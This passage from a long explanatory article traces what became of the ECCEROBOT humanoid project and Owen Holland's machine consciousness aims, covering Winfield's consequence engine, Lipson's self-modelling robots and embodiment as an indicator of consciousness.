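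Diamond did test one component, a controller that used the model to estimate the body's current state because signals from a robot's sensors arrive late. A second copy of the model stood in for the real robot. Performance improved significantly when the controller compensated for the right amount of delay. He also made the model less accurate and found that a controller without this compensation failed quickly. This is better than testing a model only against a perfect copy of itself, but Diamond still chose the inaccuracies, and a real torso would have differed from the model in ways he did not choose.

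### How far the project met its goals

The partners achieved the first goal. They planned three robots and built four, the last on the promised mobile base. The bodies were also good enough that a team at the University of Zurich set out in June 2012 to advance the ECCE technology and build a new humanoid, Roboy, in nine months. Work on controlling musculoskeletal robots has continued elsewhere, and *Diffusion-Based Body Schema Learning Enabling Abnormal-State Adaptation in Musculoskeletal Robots* (2026) cites the paper on ECCE-1.

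They only partly achieved the second goal. Wittmeier and colleagues write that the lack of sensors, for joint angles in particular, "prevented us from evaluating our control approaches on the full-scale robot". They succeeded with single tendons, small rigs and simulated bodies. Accuracy fell as the bodies became more human-like. The error was less than a millimetre with seven hinges, but with a full torso the controller hit a bottle only three times out of four. The tasks differed, so this isn't a fair comparison of the controllers, but it gives some idea of how much harder the full torso was.

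The partners had also promised to combine the successful strategies in a single architecture that would choose among them according to the task. They built a common software framework that could run the different robots and the simulator, but the summary describes the controllers separately and reports no experiment in which a robot switched from one to another. The ECCEROBOT objectives also included measuring how information flows between the robot's body, sensors and motors to characterise its natural movements, but the summary contains no such measurements.

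The final evaluation was supposed to compare the robot with the results of RobotCub, the European project that produced the iCub, a humanoid about a metre tall with 53 degrees of freedom. The iCub would have made a good comparison because, although it has some tendons, its cables don't stretch and its shoulders and spine are conventional joints. If both robots had reached for the same bottles, the ECCEROBOT team could have learned whether human-like muscles and bones helped, and how much they reduced accuracy.

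Wittmeier and colleagues report no comparison of this kind. They mention the iCub only as an example of a robot that performs its tasks impressively but has produced few new findings about human motor control. That may be true, but their own robots hadn't produced many yet either. The project planned to put its evaluation in separate test reports, which may have included a comparison. However, the full torso couldn't run the new controllers, so it would not have done well in one.

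The summary reports no human-like cognitive features. The closest is the pendulum's discovery of what its muscles do, which resembles a very early stage of human development. ECCEROBOT's *File Repository* lists publications on imagination and episodic memory, but that work used CRONOS and SIMNOS. The project never had a full-size body under good enough control to test whether a human-like body leads to human-like cognition, so it didn't refute the idea.

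Wittmeier and colleagues called their results encouraging, but wrote that they had "barely exploited the potential" of the anthropomimetic design. They were thinking especially of morphological computation, in which the body's mechanics do work that a controller would otherwise do. CRONOS's passive coordination, which turned the jerk of one motor into a smooth movement of the whole body, might be an example. Most of the new controllers treated such effects as disturbances to correct. The pendulum and reaching experiments were attempts to use them, but in 2013 Diamond and Holland were still analysing whether the simulated torso had learned to use its springiness.

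## What became of the consciousness aim after 2011

Holland had intended to return to machine consciousness at the end of ECCEROBOT, but the project finished in 2011 without a full-size body that anyone could control well. The later publications selected on the University of Sussex's *Owen Holland* page are about the history of cybernetics and the control of elastic robots. But in 2017 he tried to pursue machine consciousness through a company, and he also proposed moving most of the work into virtual worlds. Meanwhile, other roboticists were using self-simulation to make robots safer or to help them cope with damage.

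### A company and a prediction

The talk that Conscious Entities criticised in 2017 included a prediction that anyone under thirty would meet a conscious robot. Holland, who was 70, replied to the post that he couldn't wait half a century for the meeting, so he had spent the previous couple of weeks setting up Conscious Machines Ltd in the business incubator of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Its project was "similar but far from identical" to the one in the talk, and he described the company's temporary web page as "very gung ho".

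He also predicted that machine consciousness research would move into private companies, as much of AI research recently had. He expected that within three years all the major AI businesses would have machine consciousness teams working with real or virtual robots, and that there might be well-paid jobs for philosophers.

It is unclear what the company went on to do. Holland's list of selected publications includes nothing from it, but the list stops in 2017, so this is weak evidence.

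Holland's prediction that every major company would have a team trying to make robots or simulated agents conscious almost certainly failed. By 2020 the large AI companies employed many people to work on robots and simulated agents, but no major company is known to have had such a team. His analogy with AI research was also weak. Companies had invested in AI because it improved their products, and nobody had yet shown that machine consciousness would do the same.

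Some private work did begin later, but on a much smaller scale and in specialist organisations, which is some way from what Holland predicted. An encyclopaedia entry on PrivacyTools describes Conscium, a company that studies whether machines could have conscious experiences and is setting up a laboratory for brain-like computer hardware. Its advisers include Seth and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms. Solms discussed what it would take to build a conscious mind from scratch in *Engineering Consciousness*, a podcast from the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines (PRISM).

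### Treating consciousness as engineering

In the summer of 2017, the Californian research institute SRI International held eight workshops on whether technology could become conscious. *Technology and Consciousness* (Rushby and Sanchez, 2018) summarises a talk in which Holland called machine consciousness an engineering discipline. He wanted theories an engineer could build from, which would state that in a system of type W, some components X will show characteristics of type Y under some circumstances Z.

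For CRONOS, W might be a robot with a self-model and a world model, X the self-model, Y Metzinger's transparency, and Z the times when the robot is tracking its own body. Holland thought the human brain was an example of W, but that nobody could specify X, Y and Z in enough detail. He had the same complaint about predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its models when the predictions are wrong. He said that even if such theories were correct, they did not address the hard problem.

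*Forget the Bat* (2020) goes further, arguing that two things have harmed the young field of machine consciousness. One is the legacy of the "something it is like" idea of consciousness, which Thomas Nagel made famous in "What is it like to be a bat?", the essay the title refers to. The other is an inclination to think of living things as fundamentally different from other physical systems. As a remedy, the paper proposes treating the field as engineering from start to finish. Holland probably wrote it, since its argument is so close to that of his 2017 talk. The Sussex page doesn't list it, but it lists nothing else from after 2017 either.

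The complaint about the bat is partly fair. Nothing Holland's team could have built in Essex would have shown that there was something it was like to be CRONOS, and a requirement that no result could satisfy doesn't help a designer much. People also built useful thermometers long before they understood what heat was. But they could put two thermometers in the same boiling water and see whether they agreed. Machine consciousness has no comparable check, so an engineer who stops asking about experience has to measure something else, such as planning or report.

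The engineering approach lets the work continue without the premise Holland's argument most depended on, that a robot with the right self-model has experiences. It gives no new reason to believe that premise, so it changes the question more than it defends his original claim about experience.

Holland and Goodman had already declined to define consciousness in 2003, so the change wasn't sudden. Alan Winfield, an old friend, once asked Holland how he would know if he had built a conscious machine. Winfield told the science magazine Nautilus that Holland answered, "we don't, but we might learn something interesting on the way."

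The engineering approach may still produce useful machines, even if they have no experiences. Rushby and Sanchez point out that simulating consciousness is much the same as having it when only function matters. A program that simulates planning, for example, can produce a good plan. At the last workshop, Holland suggested that applications would mainly use the abilities that consciousness makes possible in people, or the components that underlie it. His examples included imagination, memory for past events and awareness of other minds.

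The paper's other complaint, about living things, is harder to accept as it stands. Some people may well think life is special out of habit, but Seth has specific reasons for thinking so. He concludes that real artificial consciousness is unlikely on AI's current path, but more plausible as AI becomes more like brains or living things. An engineer could treat that likeness as a design requirement, though it would be expensive to meet.

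### A robot with no physical body

Holland called his proposal at the last workshop "The engineers of souls", after a remark of Stalin's about writers. He wanted to study several agents together in a rich and changing world, but thought that using real robots would be too slow and inflexible, so he proposed virtual robots in a virtual world. The environment would be an accurate copy of a real place, and each virtual robot would be an accurate, physics-based copy of a real one, with exactly the same controller.

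Simulation lets an experimenter run many copies of the world at once, faster than real time, and record every state of every agent. Holland would no longer have to wait for Knight to repair a physical robot. Controllers could learn or evolve over millions of virtual experiments before the experimenters repeated one of them with real robots.

The proposal also makes the human-like body look less important. Rushby and Sanchez, reviewing CRONOS and its successor, doubted that complex robots had "added a great deal" to the experiments, and noted that the robots had made the engineering harder. Holland didn't go that far, since he still wanted to check results in the real world, but most of the research would now take place in simulation.

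*Forget the Bat* acknowledges a theoretical problem with such systems: it is unclear what to think about the possible consciousness of a wholly virtual one. For example, the same controller could run twice. The first time, it controls a physical arm reaching for a cup. Sensors report that the elbow is at 40 degrees and that the fingers have touched something, and the controller updates its self-model and closes the hand. The second time, a simulator sends it the same numbers at the same moments. The controller goes through the same steps, but there is no arm or cup.

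If the self-model is conscious because of how it works inside the controller, it should be equally conscious whether the controller is connected to the physical arm or to the simulator. The body is then just one way of supplying the right numbers, and Holland and Knight's bones and tendons were unnecessary, except perhaps for finding out what those numbers should be. If a physical body is essential, the self-model is conscious only when the controller is connected to the arm. But then an engineer could switch on the robot's consciousness by replacing the simulator with the arm, although nothing inside the controller would change and the robot would report no difference.

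The best reply to Rees's point about simulated weather was that a robot's self-model has real effects. That reply also fails for the virtual robot, because its hand and the cup are as simulated as the storm. Holland could answer that the self-model still controls another part of the program. This is true, but parts of a weather simulation also affect each other, as when simulated wind moves simulated clouds.

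Someone who accepts that the right computations are enough for consciousness can say that the virtual robot is conscious. Metzinger's warning about artificial suffering then becomes more serious. CRONOS was one robot, which its builders could have switched off, but evolving a controller over millions of experiments might involve millions of agents, most of which would fail at their tasks before being deleted.

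### Winfield's consequence engine

Winfield took self-simulation in a more practical direction at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, which he had helped to found. His main aim was safety. In *Robots with internal models*, he describes a robot that simulates each of its possible next actions, along with the objects and people nearby, and evaluates what would happen. This mechanism, which he calls a consequence engine, runs alongside the ordinary controller and blocks dangerous actions, but otherwise leaves the controller to choose.

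He illustrates this with a robot and a person who is walking towards a hole. The robot can turn left, go straight ahead, turn right or stand still. The simulation gives each outcome a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and Winfield supplies these values as an example:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
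| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

If the robot considered only its own safety, it would turn left or stand still. Winfield adds a higher-priority rule that the robot must choose the action least dangerous for the person, unless all actions are equally safe for her. The robot therefore turns right and bumps into her, which prevents the fall.

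Christian Blum, a visiting PhD student, implemented the engine on small wheeled robots called e-pucks in the first half of 2014. According to Winfield's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014), it could simulate about 30 possible actions every half second, projecting each one about 70 cm ahead. The simulator ran on a laptop connected to the robot over wifi, rather than on the robot itself.

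This speed was possible because the simulation was very simple, with robots driving around a two-dimensional world. ECCEROBOT's simulation was slower, running at about a quarter of real time on a powerful workstation, according to a figure cited in Winfield's chapter. At that speed, a two-second reach takes eight seconds to simulate, and comparing 30 of them takes four minutes.

In one experiment, the robot kept a second e-puck, which stood in for the person, out of a danger zone by gently colliding with it. Winfield's team then sent two robots towards danger at once, so the rescuer could usually save only one. In 14 of 33 trials, it dithered so long that it saved neither.

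The dithering probably occurred because the engine started again every half second, with nothing to favour its previous choice. When two robots are in almost equal danger, a small movement by either can change which rescue looks better. A small bonus for continuing the current rescue might have saved more robots, but it would not have determined which one deserved saving.

In his chapter, Winfield writes that a robot's model of itself accounts for the "self" in "self-aware", but that awareness depends on what the robot does with the model. As evidence, he wants the robot to behave suitably in new situations that it has not been programmed to handle and has not evolved or learned to handle. The behaviour must also come from the robot's perception of where it and others are, and from its assessment of what they might do. He mostly sets aside whether such a robot is "really" self-aware.

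The rescue is modest evidence of self-awareness in this functional sense. The programmers wrote the rule about danger, but the robot worked out which movement would satisfy it from where everyone was. The rescue isn't evidence of experience, and Winfield called his robot an "ethical zombie" that behaves well because of its programming. But he thinks conscious machines should be possible, and he told Nautilus he'd like to think his work was a step towards them.

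In his design, the simulated robot runs a copy of the real robot's controller, so it reacts as the real one would. CRONOS's self-model apparently lacked this. The self-model in his design therefore covers some of the robot's decisions as well as its body, which is a little closer to the brain modelling itself that Dawkins had in mind. But the copy doesn't contain another consequence engine, so the robot can't simulate itself running simulations.

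CRONOS was not the first physical robot to simulate itself in its surroundings. Winfield credits Vaughan and Zuluaga (2006) with perhaps the first experimental demonstration of a robot using a self-model to foresee and avoid unsafe actions. In 2011, O'Dowd and colleagues put a simulator inside each of a group of small wheeled robots. Each robot used its simulator to evolve new controllers and replaced the one in use about once a minute. These robots had much simpler bodies than CRONOS, so their designers could concentrate on what the simulation was for.

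### Robots that learn their own bodies

Engineers supplied the self-models in CRONOS and in Winfield's robots, but the roboticist Hod Lipson and his colleagues built robots that learn their own. The first, which Lipson described with Josh Bongard and Victor Zykov in 2006, was a four-legged machine shaped like a starfish. It started without a model of how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and searched for simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way. Several different bodies usually fitted the data, so it next chose a movement that would make those bodies tilt differently from one another.

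Once it had a good model, the robot used it to work out how to walk. The experimenters then removed part of a leg. The old model no longer predicted the robot's movements, so the robot learned a new one and found a different way to walk.

The robot's self-model, then, included part of a leg that was no longer there, a real example of the phantom limb that Holland had suggested in his lecture. It lasted only a short time because the designers had built the robot to correct such mistakes.

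Hu, Lin and Lipson (2025), in *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves*, had robots learn from short videos of their own movements instead of from tilt measurements. They compared this to people watching themselves in a mirror. The system learned the robot's shape and how its motor commands changed its position, without engineers having to describe its joints. The robot could then plan movements in its learned simulation, detect when its body had changed and recover from damage.

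The three researchers present this ability as a step towards self-awareness. Their results support that claim if self-awareness means having an accurate and useful model of one's own body, but they give no evidence about whether the robot feels that it has a body. The ability to detect damage counts slightly against transparency in Metzinger's sense, because a robot that compares its self-model with a video and concludes that the model is out of date is treating it as a model.

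Lipson's robots nevertheless acquired a self-model from experience, which Holland had wanted and CRONOS never did. ECCEROBOT's automatic fitting had come closer than CRONOS, but people had already chosen the parts of the model it fitted.

The robots did not test Holland and Goodman's idea that one model would split in two as the world became harder. According to Winfield's chapter, the starfish robot modelled itself but not its environment. Its designers had decided in advance that it would model its body, so no split was needed.

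### The hardware and its descendants

CRONOS is now in the Science Museum in London. The robot most closely related to it outside ECCEROBOT is Roboy, a child-like humanoid with a 3D-printed skeleton and 48 motors that pull on springy tendons. A Zurich team presented Roboy in March 2013, and it spent several years in Munich before returning to Zurich in 2020. A related European project, Myorobotics, developed the design into a kit of bones, joints and muscles that other researchers could use to build tendon-driven robots. Knight's company, The Robot Studio, turned to cheap robots that many people could build. It worked with the AI company Hugging Face on the SO-100, an open-source arm, and on HopeJR, a low-cost humanoid announced in 2025. The SO-100 has motors in its joints, the conventional arrangement that Knight and Holland had avoided in CRONOS.

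### Embodiment as an indicator of consciousness

Some consciousness researchers now assess AI systems using lists of indicators, which are properties that scientific theories associate with consciousness. A system with more of them is a better candidate, though no single one is decisive. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) published an influential list in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. Their indicator for embodiment requires a system to model how its outputs affect its inputs, including some systematic effects, and to use this model in perception or control. For example, when a robot turns its head to the left, everything it sees moves to the right. A robot that predicts this can tell whether it moved or the room did.

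This is essentially a forward model, a much easier requirement to meet than Holland's. CRONOS met it if SIMNOS predicted what the robot's eye would see after a push and the robot used that prediction to choose a push. Gamez's small eye controller met it too, because it predicted the view from each eye position before moving. The indicator doesn't require a separate self-model or a human-like skeleton, and it doesn't mention transparency.

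A simulated body may also be enough. Butlin, Long and colleagues include a virtual rodent among their case studies, which they can do because they assume, as a working hypothesis, that the right computations are sufficient for consciousness. Seth questions this assumption, but if it holds, it largely removes the problem of the wholly virtual robot.
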